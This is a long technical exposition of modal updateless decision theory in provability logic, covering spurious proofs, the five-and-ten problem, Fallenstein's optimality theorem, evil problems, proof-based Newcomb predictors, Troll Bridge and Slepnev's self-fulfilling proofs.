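1. Suppose t and U ≠ 0. Then PA is consistent, since otherwise the ten would pay 0.
2. The agent takes the ten only if its search succeeds, so □(t → U = 10).
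3. PA can verify that a successful search makes the agent take the ten, so □t.
4. PA therefore proves U = 10. Since it is consistent, it does not also prove t → U = 0.
5. But if PA does not prove t → U = 0, then adding the sentence "t and U ≠ 0" to PA gives a consistent theory.

PA together with "t and U ≠ 0" proves that PA with this sentence added is consistent. The enlarged theory thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes "t and U ≠ 0", which means it proves t → U = 0.

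PA does not prove t → U ≠ 0, because that sentence is false at step 0. If a missing proof counts as an infinitely long one, the conjecture implies that if the agent had taken the ten, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Both conclusions seem wrong, since the consistency of arithmetic shouldn't depend on which banknote someone takes. The post allows that one might be unsure about the counterfactual and give some probability to both 0 and 10, but a method that is certain of 0 would still be surprising.

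According to the post, the problem lies in line 2 of the argument, which it calls "causally backwards". The search causes the action, but in line 2 the search's success is inferred from the action. This inference is logically valid, and detectives also reason from effects to causes, but it doesn't tell us what would happen if the action were different. In a causal Bayesian network, we answer that question by cutting the links between a variable and its causes, setting the variable, and following only its effects. The post notes that nobody yet has a good counterpart of this operation for logical statements.

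One reply is that counterfactuals depend on a state of knowledge. Someone who reasons only in PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, and might accept that it would be inconsistent if the agent took the ten. This reply is weak because ignorance should leave the payoff of the ten open, yet PA proves a definite link between the agent's action and PA's consistency. The link comes from how the agent searches. If the agent asks its questions in the reverse order, PA proves the opposite, that taking the ten implies consistency.

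The example also works when both proofs exist. The post shows this by having the agent consider only proofs of length at most n. The argument for t → U = 0 still works, with a proof whose length grows only logarithmically in n. PA now also proves t → U = 10, since one can refute t by running the agent and seeing that it takes the five. But any such proof must be longer than n, because the agent would have taken the ten if it had found one.

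Later attempts to save the idea have had mixed results. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* credits the counterexample to "Sam" and proposes a related way of comparing proof lengths, but an update reports that Sam refuted this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* bases counterfactuals on proof length within a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. This gives well-defined answers about impossible situations, but it requires a generalised kind of probability distribution.

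Modal UDT takes the five because it cannot prove the true statement t → U = 10. The spurious proof of t → U = 0 does not affect the choice, since the agent stops before it checks for a payoff of 0.

### Adding the missing axiom

The obvious remedy is to let the agent use the axiom ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent". GL has no separate box for provability in a stronger theory, but it doesn't need one when the extra axiom φ is itself a modal formula. By the deduction theorem of ordinary logic, PA with the axiom φ proves ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ. So

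□(φ → ψ)

means "ψ is provable in PA+φ". Several axioms can be joined into one with "and".

With ¬□⊥ as φ, the ten-first version of modal UDT begins by asking

□(¬□⊥ → (t → U = 10)).

Since U = 10 is equivalent to t ∧ ¬□⊥, the formula inside the box is a tautology. The boxed statement is therefore true at every step, so t is equivalent to ⊤ and the agent takes the ten. PA alone proves that this agent takes the ten, but proving that it gets 10 requires the extra axiom, because the payoff at step 0 is 0.

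If the agent with this axiom asks about the five first, the question that always gets a yes comes second on its list. The first question is whether the five provably pays 10, which amounts to □(¬□⊥ → t). That formula is true at steps 0 and 1 and false afterwards, so t is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. The agent takes the ten whichever order it uses.

An added axiom must be true, not merely consistent with PA. If the ten-first agent is given □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") instead, its theory PA+□⊥ is consistent but not sound. This theory proves that the agent takes the ten, and therefore, vacuously, that taking the five pays 10. The agent finds no earlier proof that the ten pays 10, because at step 0 the ten pays 0. It therefore takes the five because of a false statement and gets 5. Modal UDT's protection against spurious proofs depends on searching in a sound theory, and PA+φ is sound only if φ is true.

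### Problems that depend only on the action

Fallenstein proved in November 2014 that a suitable axiom exists for a large class of problems, the provably extensional ones, where the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes.

To state the condition, let a₁, …, aₘ and b₁, …, bₘ describe two agents with m actions each, and let P₁, …, Pₙ be the formulas for the outcomes. The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

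(a₁ ↔ b₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₘ ↔ bₘ) → (Pⱼ(a) ↔ Pⱼ(b))

for every outcome j. If no action variable occurs inside a box, this is a propositional tautology, so GL proves it. The universe that pays according to the consistency of PA passes this test. It does contain a box, but only around ⊥.

This is a stronger requirement than treating agents alike when GL proves their formulas equivalent, which every modal decision problem already does. The ten-first and five-first agents both take the ten in the plain problem, but GL does not prove their formulas equivalent, so a universe whose formula put the action inside a provability box could pay them differently.

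Fallenstein proposes extensionality as a formal version of fairness. A fair problem rewards or punishes agents only for what they do, whatever reasoning leads them to do it. Each action i in such a problem has one true outcome, f(i), which is the same for every agent that takes it. A fair problem can still be difficult, because f may be hard to work out.

### The optimality theorem

**Theorem (Fallenstein).** For every provably extensional problem, there is a true variable-free formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any modal agent can get.

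The proof puts the true table of outcomes into the axiom. Let Pⱼ(i) be the formula Pⱼ with ⊤ in place of aᵢ and ⊥ in place of the other actions. It means that outcome j occurs for an agent that simply takes action i. Pⱼ(i) has no variables, so it is true or false, and for each i exactly one of the formulas P₁(i), …, Pₙ(i) is true, namely the one for outcome f(i). The axiom φ is the conjunction of these true formulas, one for each action.

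In the universe above, replacing t with ⊤ in the formula for "the ten pays 10" gives ⊤ ∧ ¬□⊥, and replacing t with ⊥ in the formula for "the five pays 5" gives ¬⊥. The conjunction of these results is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the general recipe yields the same axiom we added by hand.

Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so no agent can do better than the best outcome in the table. Call this outcome j\*, and let i\* be the first action on modal UDT's list that leads to it. We need to show that modal UDT's search stops at the pair (j\*, i\*).

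**The search stops at this pair or earlier.** Within PA+φ, if the agent takes i\*, then its action formulas have the same truth values as those of an agent that always takes i\*. By provable extensionality, both agents get the same outcome, which is j\* by φ. So PA+φ proves "if the agent takes i\*, outcome j\* occurs", and the oracle answers yes if the search reaches this pair.

**The agent does not stop earlier.** Suppose PA+φ proves, for some earlier pair (j, i), that action i leads to outcome j. Take the first such pair. The agent then takes action i and gets j, because PA+φ is sound. Since the pair is earlier, j is either better than j\* or equal to it. It cannot be better, because no agent can get a better outcome than j\*. If j equals j\*, then i comes before i\*, which contradicts the choice of i\* as the first action that leads to j\*.

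The first half failed for the agent with PA alone, and the second half is the argument that showed modal UDT is safe from spurious proofs in the plain problem.

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version of this theorem for agents with a limit on proof length. That version was more complicated, and it was still unpublished when Fallenstein posted the modal version.

### A consistency axiom is always enough

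One objection to the theorem as it stands is that the answer is already in the axiom, since an agent given the true payoff of every action hardly needs a clever decision theory. Two improvements weaken what the agent must be given.

The first came from a reader's comment, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains Fallenstein's proof. Let T be any modal decision theory. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves which action T takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as T. By extensionality, PA+φ also proves that modal UDT would get T's outcome by taking T's action. The search therefore stops at that action-outcome pair or at an earlier one with an outcome at least as good. Because PA+φ is sound, the agent gets the outcome in the pair where the search stops. PA+φ only has to prove the outcome of one action instead of all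 of them, and this can be an action that some rival theory already takes.

The second improvement appears in the comments on the same post, which credit it to Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. It removes the need to tailor the axiom to the problem. Every variable-free formula settles on its true value at some step k, so if φ is true, PA proves ¬□ᵏ⊥ → φ. An agent with the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ can therefore prove everything it could have proved with φ. Since ¬□ᵏ⊥ is also true, the proof of the theorem goes through unchanged. **For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome if it has a strong enough consistency axiom.**

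The fact about settled values is first described in the comments as an unpublished folk theorem. According to a later note, it is in the work of George Boolos, who wrote the standard textbook on provability logic. According to another note, the result should also hold for the version of modal UDT that plays chicken. The optimality theorem rests on unrefereed forum posts, though its proof is short enough to check by hand.

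Each of the axioms ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on is stronger than the one before, so if one is sufficient, every later one is too. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* defines a series of theories in which PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+n proves the same sentences as PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥.

We can use the earlier bound on when values settle to decide how far along the series to go. If the formulas of a problem contain at most b different boxed formulas, everything in the table of outcomes settles by step b. So an agent that searches in PA+b gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem of that size. Whoever builds the agent needs to know how many different boxed formulas the problem can contain, but not which outcome each action leads to.

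If the agent's axiom is too weak, the original failure recurs. Suppose the ten pays 10 if ¬□□⊥ holds and 0 otherwise. The ten-first agent with the axiom ¬□⊥ takes the ten at steps 0 and 1 and the five from step 2 on, so t is equivalent to □□⊥ and the agent gets 5. With ¬□□⊥ as its axiom, it takes the ten.

One could try to avoid choosing the strength of the axioms in advance by adding to them as the search goes on. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* defines such an agent, "escalating" modal UDT, which adds one more consistency axiom for each successive proof search. According to a comment there, this lets later searches use the fact that earlier ones failed, which a single fixed theory can't always prove. The starting axioms must still be strong enough. In the universe that pays 10 if PA is consistent, an escalating agent that starts with PA alone first searches for a proof that taking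 the ten pays 10, and finds none. Its later searches include the axiom needed for that proof, but they are for proofs of other statements, so the agent takes the five.

### Evil problems

The optimality theorem relies on an axiom added after the problem is given. If the agent must be fixed first, no modal decision theory is best on every extensional problem. The forum user drnickbone first argued this informally, and Fallenstein then turned the argument into a theorem of provability logic.

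Let T be any modal decision theory with two actions. An agent must take one of two sealed envelopes, left or right. The universe puts the five in the envelope that T would take in this same problem, and the ten in the other. T therefore gets 5, as does any agent that acts like T, while any agent that acts differently gets 10. Fallenstein calls this the "evil" problem for T.

Let l mean that the agent takes the left envelope, and b that T would take it. The payoffs are:

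- U = 10 ↔ ¬(l ↔ b)
- U = 5 ↔ (l ↔ b)

The fixed point theorem lets us define b by what T does in a problem that itself mentions b, because T refers to the universe only inside boxes. When the agent is T, l and b are the same, so "the payoff is 10" becomes ⊥ and "the payoff is 5" becomes ⊤. To find b, we put these two constants into T's formula for taking the left envelope. The resulting formula doesn't contain l, and l occurs only outside boxes in the payoffs, so the problem is provably extensional. The problem's source code mentions T, but T gets the same payoff as any other agent that takes the same envelope.

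When there are more than two actions, the universe gives the best outcome for every action except the one T takes, which gets the second-best.

Suppose T is modal UDT using PA, with the left envelope first on its list. Since T gets 5 whatever it does, its questions about a payoff of 10 reduce to □¬b and □b, and it takes the left envelope if neither gets a yes. The equation is

b ↔ □¬b ∨ ¬□b.

This equation is the same as that of the agent that plays chicken in the plain problem, and its fixed point is □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥. The formula is true, so modal UDT takes the left envelope, but the ten is in the right one. An agent that always takes the right envelope gets 10.

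Modal UDT can also get 10 in this problem if it has a stronger axiom. The next table compares modal UDT using PA with modal UDT using PA+2, which has the axiom ¬□□⊥. The universe still fills the envelopes according to the version with PA.

| Step | Modal UDT with PA takes | Envelope with the ten | Modal UDT with PA+2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | right | left |
| 1 | right | left | left |
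| 2 | left | right | left |
| 3 | left | right | right |
| 4 | left | right | right |

PA+2 proves b, and therefore that the right envelope contains the ten. From step 3 on, the stronger agent no longer finds a proof that taking the left envelope pays 10. It then searches for a proof that taking the right one does, finds it, and takes the right envelope.

### Does the winner only compute for longer?

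A commenter on Fallenstein's post about evil problems objected that such problems don't show any agent to be wiser than another. An agent that beats T by reasoning has to work out what T does, so it has to think strictly longer than T, and it is no surprise that it does better. The problem contains a computational question chosen to be slightly too hard for T, and T could do just as well if someone told it what its rival had decided. The commenter therefore proposed the weaker standard that a decision theory match its rivals when it has the same information. The first improvement of the optimality theorem shows that modal UDT meets a standard of this kind on provably extensional problems.

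The objection also applies to modal agents, with axioms in place of thinking time. All these agents have an oracle, so none of them runs out of time. In the example, the stronger agent's only advantage is that PA+2 proves b and PA doesn't. The agent that always takes the right envelope wins without proving anything, but someone who wanted to choose that agent for good reasons would have to establish b first.

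The same commenter suggested that an agent might escape by choosing at random, if the universe can't observe the result. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case. The universe can offer N options and put the prize behind the one that the theory is least likely to take, breaking ties in a fixed way. No theory gives its least likely option a probability above 1/N, so it wins with probability at most 1/N. An agent that works out the prize's location wins every time.

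### Why both theorems hold

The optimality theorem starts with a problem and gives an axiom strong enough for it, while the construction of evil problems starts with a decision theory, which includes the agent's axiom. Modal UDT with PA and modal UDT with PA+2 are therefore different decision theories, and each has its own evil problem. The agent with PA+2 solves the PA agent's evil problem but fails its own.

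Modal UDT with PA+n gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem with at most n boxed formulas. Its own evil problem must therefore contain more than n, and it does because the universe has to include a description of what the agent does. Raising n lets the agent handle more problems, but its evil problem grows too, so no choice of n eliminates it.

An agent that could use all the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ at once would do better than any of these. It would get the best outcome in every provably extensional modal problem, by the same proof as before, because one of its axioms is strong enough for each problem and all of them are true, so none can lead it to a false conclusion. This agent isn't a modal decision theory, because no single formula φ is equivalent to its infinitely many axioms, and so □(φ → ψ) can't express what it proves. The theorem about evil problems therefore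 doesn't apply to it. It too has an evil problem, but the universe in that problem would have to be defined using provability in the larger theory, which the box of GL doesn't describe.

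## A ten withheld from agents that provably refuse it

The optimality theorem covers universes that respond only to what an agent does. When the payoff also depends on what PA can prove about the agent, modal UDT can miss the ten even though the universe pays 10 to every agent that takes it. Fallenstein built such a universe out of the five-and-ten problem:

```
U:  if A takes the ten:
        if PA proves that A does not take the ten, return 0
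        otherwise return 10
    otherwise return 5
```

As formulas, the payoffs are:

- U = 10 ↔ t ∧ ¬□¬t
- U = 5 ↔ ¬t
- U = 0 ↔ t ∧ □¬t

No agent actually gets 0 in this universe. If PA proves that an agent doesn't take the ten, then the agent doesn't take it, because PA is sound. For example, an agent that takes the ten without any reasoning has ⊤ as its formula for t. It would get 0 only if PA proved the contradiction ¬⊤, so it gets 10.

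### The Löbian argument

Modal UDT, searching in PA and asking about the ten first, takes the five. Fallenstein's proof first shows that PA proves t → □¬t, "if the agent takes the ten, then PA proves that it doesn't". By Löb's theorem, it is enough to derive this sentence inside PA from the assumption that PA proves it:

1. Suppose □(t → □¬t). An agent that takes the ten when □¬t holds gets 0, so □(t → U = 0).
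2. Suppose also t. PA proves ¬t → U = 5, so the search ends at the latest when the agent asks whether the five provably pays 5. The agent takes the ten only if an earlier question about the ten got a yes, which means □(t → U = 10) or □(t → U = 5).
3. Either proof contradicts t → U = 0 on the assumption t. Together with line 1 it gives □¬t.
4. So PA proves □(t → □¬t) → (t → □¬t), and by Löb's theorem it proves t → □¬t.

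Now suppose the agent really took the ten. Since PA proves only truths, □¬t would be true, and then so would ¬t. This is a contradiction, so the agent takes the five. The calculation by steps agrees:

| Step | □(t → U = 10) | □t | □¬t | t | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | 0 |
| 1 | false | true | false | false | 5 |
| 2 | false | false | false | false | 5 |
| 3 | false | false | false | false | 5 |

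The fixed point for t is □⊥, as it was in the universe that pays 10 if PA is consistent.

This result also has a shorter proof. The sentence t → U = 10 amounts to t → ¬□¬t, whose contrapositive is □¬t → ¬t. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that sentence only if it proves ¬t. So in this universe, **if PA proves that taking the ten pays 10, it also proves that the agent won't take the ten.** This holds however the agent chooses. For modal UDT, it reduces the equation to t ↔ □¬t.

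Modal UDT gets the ten by checking the five first in the universe that pays 10 if PA is consistent, but not in this one. The five-first version takes the five at step 0. At step 1 it takes the ten, but □¬t is still true, so the payoff is 0. From step 2 on it takes the five again.

### What stronger axioms change

Fallenstein made two remarks about stronger axioms that don't fit together. One was that modal UDT takes the five here even with a stronger proof system, and the other was that the proof covers only the agent that uses PA. Each turns out to be right for one order of the questions. With the axiom ¬□⊥ added, the two versions do the following:

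| Step | Ten-first takes | Payoff | Five-first takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the ten | 0 | the five | 5 |
| 1 | the ten | 10 | the five | 5 |
| 2 | the ten | 10 | the ten | 0 |
| 3 | the ten | 10 | the five | 5 |
| 4 | the ten | 10 | the five | 5 |

For the ten-first agent, t is equivalent to ⊤, and it gets 10. The five-first agent still ends up with the five.

At the first step where an agent takes the ten, it has taken the five at every earlier step, so □¬t is true and the ten pays 0. An agent can prove that the ten pays 10 only if its axioms rule this step out. The ten-first agent first takes the ten at step 0, which its axiom ¬□⊥ rules out because ¬□⊥ is false there. A five-first agent with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ first takes the ten at step n + 1, but its axiom rules out only the steps below n. Raising n moves both the step and the cutoff up equally, so no axiom of this form lets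 a five-first agent prove that the ten pays 10.

Fallenstein's definition puts the ten first, so adding the axiom ¬□⊥ is enough for that agent. But we can rewrite the universe to pay 0 for the ten if the stronger agent's own theory, PA+1, proves ¬t. That agent then takes the ten at steps 0 and 1, where the ten pays 0, and the five from step 2 on. An agent that always takes the ten still gets 10. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* uses such a universe against escalating modal UDT, which adds a consistency axiom for each search. If the universe's own theory has more consistency axioms than the agent makes searches, the agent takes the five and does worse than one that always takes the ten.

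Fallenstein suspected, without trying to prove it, that the original problem is not provably extensional. Comparing an agent whose formula is ⊤ with one whose formula is ¬□⊥ confirms this. Both take the ten at step 1, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0, because the first also took the ten at step 0 and the second took the five. Since the same action at the same step can give different payoffs, GL can't prove that the payoff depends only on the action. The payoff does in fact depend only on the action, since the ten pays 10 to any agent that takes it, but the optimality theorem needs GL to prove this.

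### Counterfactuals read off models of PA

Fallenstein's diagnosis uses *models* of PA, which are structures in which the axioms of PA are true. The natural numbers are the standard model. Other models also contain elements larger than every natural number, and such an element can satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" even though no such proof exists. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA.

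The questions that modal UDT asks its oracle can therefore also be read as questions about models. Taking the ten provably yields u exactly when U = u holds in every model in which the agent takes the ten. These models serve as the possible worlds in which the agent evaluates its actions, although only the standard one describes arithmetic correctly.

In the standard model, the agent takes the five. Since t is equivalent to □⊥, the agent takes the ten only in models that contain a "proof" of a contradiction. In those models PA "proves" everything, including ¬t, so taking the ten pays 0. The agent is right about these models, but none of them describes a world where it takes the ten and arithmetic is otherwise normal.

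The same thing happens to agents that follow the chicken rule. The rule guarantees that for every action there is a model in which the agent takes it. But if the agent doesn't really take the action, that model may be one where PA "proves" that the agent won't take it, and the rule therefore makes the agent take it. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the chicken-playing agent takes the five only at step 1, where □t is true, and this does no harm because the five pays 5 in every model. Fallenstein's universe makes the payoff depend on □¬t, the sentence that distinguishes these models from the standard one.

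In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, the conference version of their earlier paper, Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak to supply the proofs UDT needs when other agents in the environment search for proofs about what UDT will do. They also doubt that the logical implications of "the agent takes a" are the right way to formalize what would happen if it took a. Fallenstein's universe supports the second worry more than the first, because PA does supply a proof about each action there, but the proof about taking the ten is misleading.

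### Another agent, or the same agent acting otherwise

Modal UDT's choice in this universe is not obviously a mistake, because there are two ways to judge it. We can compare what modal UDT got with what a different agent would have got in its place, or with what modal UDT itself would have got by acting differently. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the first comparison physical and the second logical. The optimality theorem uses the physical comparison. Kenny Easwaran and the others who proved its first version had discussed both and chose the physical one because it looked easier to reason about. The post describes the logical comparison as closer to what we really care about.

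The two standards disagree about evil problems, which reward an agent for differing from some fixed decision theory T. Another agent can easily beat T on T's evil problem. But if T had picked the other envelope, the five would have been in that one instead, so T did nothing wrong by the logical standard.

To make the logical standard exact, the post says that an action *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and PA does not refute the action. The second condition excludes vacuous proofs. For each action there are then three cases:

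- The action leads to exactly one outcome.
- PA refutes the action. There is no model in which the agent takes it, so there is nothing from which to read off a result.
- PA doesn't refute the action, but proves no outcome for it either. Different models in which the agent takes the action give different outcomes.

In the last two cases, the definition returns no answer, which is meant to be safer than returning a wrong one. In an example from Soares, an agent with three actions always takes the third. PA proves that it doesn't take the first two, so the definition gives no outcome for them. This seems right, because if the universe's formula is ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤), nothing in it shows which constants stand for the agent's action and which are just part of the universe.

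As an example of the third case, suppose the ten pays 10 if PA is consistent, the five pays 10 if PA is inconsistent, and otherwise the payoff is 0. Fallenstein expected modal UDT to prove nothing about either action here and to fall back on its default. The calculation gives a slightly different result for the ten-first agent. It takes the ten at steps 0 and 2, where the payoffs are 0 and 10, and the five at step 1 and from step 3 on, where the payoff is always 0. So PA proves that the five pays 0, and this proof makes the agent take the five. The outcome of taking the ten is still ambiguous, as Fallenstein said.

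An agent and a universe are *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. Modal UDT then always takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. It searches outcomes from best to worst and stops when it finds a proof that some action leads to the one it is considering. It can't stop at an outcome better than any action leads to, because the proof would show that some action does lead there. It also can't skip the best outcome that an action leads to, because a proof of this exists.

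Full informativeness is slightly too narrow a condition to cover the plain five-and-ten problem. The ten-first agent provably takes the ten, so PA proves that it does not take the five, and the pair is not fully informative even though the agent does well. The post therefore calls a pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if some action provably leads to the best outcome on the list. In the second case, modal UDT gets that outcome.

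If a pair is not even sufficiently informative, we know that modal UDT may do badly. We get no such warning in Fallenstein's universe, where the pair is fully informative. Since t is equivalent to □⊥, PA proves neither t nor ¬t. It does prove t → U = 0 and ¬t → U = 5, so the ten leads to 0 and the five leads to 5. By this standard the agent chose correctly, although taking the ten plainly ought to pay 10. The pair is also fully informative in the universe that pays 10 if PA is consistent, with the same fixed point and the same two proofs.

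A comment on the post proposes a broader definition, in which an action leads to an outcome if some true axiom φ makes the implication provable without also refuting the action. This was meant to allow the stronger axioms that defeat evil problems. Under this definition the ten still leads to 0, because PA proves that implication without an extra axiom. An axiom that excludes step 0, such as ¬□⊥, rules out every case in which this agent takes the ten.

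### Two problems that no decision theory wins together

Modal UDT with suitable axioms can get the 10 in Fallenstein's original universe. One might therefore hope for some version of the optimality theorem that covers payoffs based on proofs. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found a pair of simple problems that rules out the obvious version. In both, the payoff is either 10 or 0:

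- The first universe pays 10 if PA proves that the agent takes the ten, so U = 10 ↔ □t.
- The second pays 10 if PA proves that the agent takes the five, so U = 10 ↔ □¬t.

An agent that always takes the ten wins the first problem, and an agent that always takes the five wins the second, but LaVictoire showed that no modal decision theory wins both.

A decision theory can mention the universe only inside boxes, and at step 0 every boxed sentence is true, whatever is inside the box. So the theory takes the same action at step 0 in both problems. If that action is the ten, ¬t is false at step 0 in the second problem, so PA can't prove ¬t and the theory loses that problem. If the action is the five, t is false at step 0 in the first problem, so PA can't prove t and the theory loses that one.

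Modal UDT with PA, when it checks the ten first, provably takes the ten in the first universe and gets 10. In the second universe, it takes the ten at steps 0 and 1 and the five from step 2 on. So it does take the five, as the universe requires, but PA can't prove this, and the agent gets 0.

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that the difficulty disappears if the universes search for proofs in a stronger theory such as PA+100. An agent could then take one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The commenter conjectures that, with N actions and one such universe for each action, some decision theory wins in every universe if and only if the universes use PA+M with M at least N − 1.

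This is wrong for modal decision theories, even with two actions. PA+M has the axiom ¬□ᴹ⊥, which is false at every step below M. "PA+M proves t" and "PA+M proves ¬t" are therefore both true at every step up to M, so both universes pay 10 at those steps whatever the agent does. The theory cannot tell the universes apart, so it takes the same action in both at step M. It therefore cannot win both, because winning requires taking the ten at step M in the first universe and the five in the second. An agent that could read the universe's source code could distinguish them, but modal decision theories can use only what is provable about the payoff.

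### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take only an opaque box or take both it and a second box that holds 1,000. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If the predictor works by running the agent's program, the payoff depends only on the action, and the optimality theorem applies. Fallenstein and Soares considered a predictor that fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box.

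This is the problem on which their program contradicted their whiteboard proof. According to the program and the corrected proof, modal UDT takes its default action. The steps confirm this if the agent asks about taking one box before taking both:

| Step | Opaque box | The agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | both | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | both | 1,000 |
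| 3 | empty | one box | 0 |
| 4 and later | empty | its default | 0 or 1,000 |

With four outcomes and two actions, the agent asks eight questions. From step 4 on, the answer to all eight is no, so the agent takes its default action. It gets 1,000 if the default is to take both boxes and nothing if the default is to take one.

The result depends on the order in which the agent asks its questions. If it first asks about taking both boxes, PA proves that taking one box yields 0. The agent finds no proof of anything better, so it acts on this proof. It takes one box whatever its default is, and gets 0.

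Modal UDT can't get the million in either order. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes only one box. Then PA would also prove, vacuously, that taking both pays 1,001,000. That is the best outcome on the list, and since PA is consistent, it wouldn't also prove that taking one box pays 1,001,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The argument still works if we give the agent any true axiom, since everything PA proves remains provable. An agent that always takes one box gets 1,000,000, but modal UDT doesn't, because its built-in form of the chicken rule keeps PA from proving that it takes only one box, and the predictor needs that proof.

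### Troll Bridge

A better-known problem presents the same kind of argument as a story. A traveller can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, begins with a purely logical version. Crossing gives a utility of −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 otherwise, and not crossing gives 0. Apart from the numbers, this is the same universe as in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*.

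Modal UDT therefore does not cross the bridge, and PA proves that crossing would give a utility of −10. *Troll Bridge* derives this from Löb's theorem instead of Gödel's, in much the same way as Fallenstein's proof above.

A reader objected that this depends on details of the agent's code. That is fair, since an agent that considers its actions in the other order gets the 10 in this universe. According to the post, one can change the troll to match the agent, so that it punishes whatever would count as a dumb reason for that agent. Fallenstein's universe needs less adjusting, since with PA as the proof system it defeats modal UDT in either order. It does so because it ties the payoff to a proof about the action.

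The post concedes that a proof-based agent has some excuse for staying off a bridge that it can't prove safe. An agent that weighs probabilities has less excuse. Suppose such an agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes. Its probabilistic chicken rule makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and in a tie it doesn't cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let X be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

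1. Suppose □X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X, so it expects less from crossing than from staying. It must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. This proves □X → X, and Löb's theorem gives X.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing is bad, and it stays off the bridge. The size of the loss makes no difference, because the agent never weighs the risk. It would refuse a nearly certain 10 even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001. The troll's condition, that the agent assigns probability 0 to crossing, corresponds to □¬t in Fallenstein's universe.

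Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sound, because if crossing would show that its logic is broken, and the troll punishes broken logic, then it is sensible not to cross. The reply compares this to a chess player who can force mate by giving up the queen, but wrongly rejects the sacrifice on the grounds that only poor players give up their queen and a poor player would bungle the mate. A player should judge a move by its consequences before inferring anything from it about the player. Another reader argued that someone who watches the agent step onto the bridge may rightly infer that its logic is inconsistent, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to cross. This seems the better diagnosis, and it also fits Fallenstein's universe, where PA's theorem about the ten is true of the agent but a poor basis for its choice.

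Forcing the agent to experiment doesn't obviously help. An agent that sometimes crosses at random would learn that the bridge is safe, except that the troll can blow it up in those cases too, since crossing at random isn't a good reason either. The post claims, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction may cross safely many times and then stop once it notices the Löbian proof. One commenter objected that the argument for the probabilistic agent assumes logical omniscience, since line 2 goes from "PA proves X" to "the agent is certain of X". For an agent with limited time, this step also requires showing that the agent has found the proof.

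## An agent that is handed a misleading proof

An oracle reports whether a proof exists without producing one. An ordinary program needs an actual proof, so it matters which proof it gets. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012), Slepnev separated the search from the decision, so that one program looks for a proof and the agent only checks it. He was responding to Nesov and the forum user orthonormal, who had asked for a concrete case of Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs.

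The obvious design gives the agent a proof P about what the agent does when it is given P. No such proof exists, because P would have to contain its own full text and more besides. Slepnev therefore refers to the proof by way of the program Q that produces it, whose source code can be short however long its output is:

```
U:     if A(Q()) takes the five, return 5
       otherwise return 10

A(P):  if P is a valid proof, for some action a and number u, of
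           "if A(Q()) takes a, then U = u, and
            if A(Q()) does not take a, then U ≤ u":
           take a
       otherwise decide in some other way

Q:     go through all proofs in order
       return the first proof of X
```

Let t mean that the agent takes the ten when it runs on Q's output. X is the sentence

(¬t → U = 5) and (t → U ≤ 5).

It says that the five is the best action. Q mentions X and X mentions Q, which quining allows.

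### Why Q finds a proof

The universe pays 10 for the ten, so one would expect X to have no proof and Q to search forever. Löb's theorem rules this out. Reason inside PA:

1. Suppose □X.
2. Q goes through all proofs, so it reaches a proof of X, halts and returns it.
3. The agent checks this proof. The proof is valid, and its conclusion has the required form, with the five as the action and 5 as the number. So the agent takes the five, which means ¬t.
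4. By the source code of U, the payoff is 5, so ¬t → U = 5 is true.
5. Since t is false, t → U ≤ 5 is also true. Hence X.

This shows that PA proves □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q therefore halts with a proof of X. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and takes the five.

There is no mistake to find. X is true, because the agent takes the five and thereby makes the second half of X vacuous.

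The argument is close to the one about Demski and Garrabrant's agent, except that here the bias is in Q and not in the agent. Slepnev's agent accepts a valid recommendation of either action. If Q looked instead for a proof that the ten is best, the same reasoning would show that it finds one, and the agent would take the ten. If the universe also offered a one-dollar bill, a third version of Q could get the agent to take that.

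### What the example establishes

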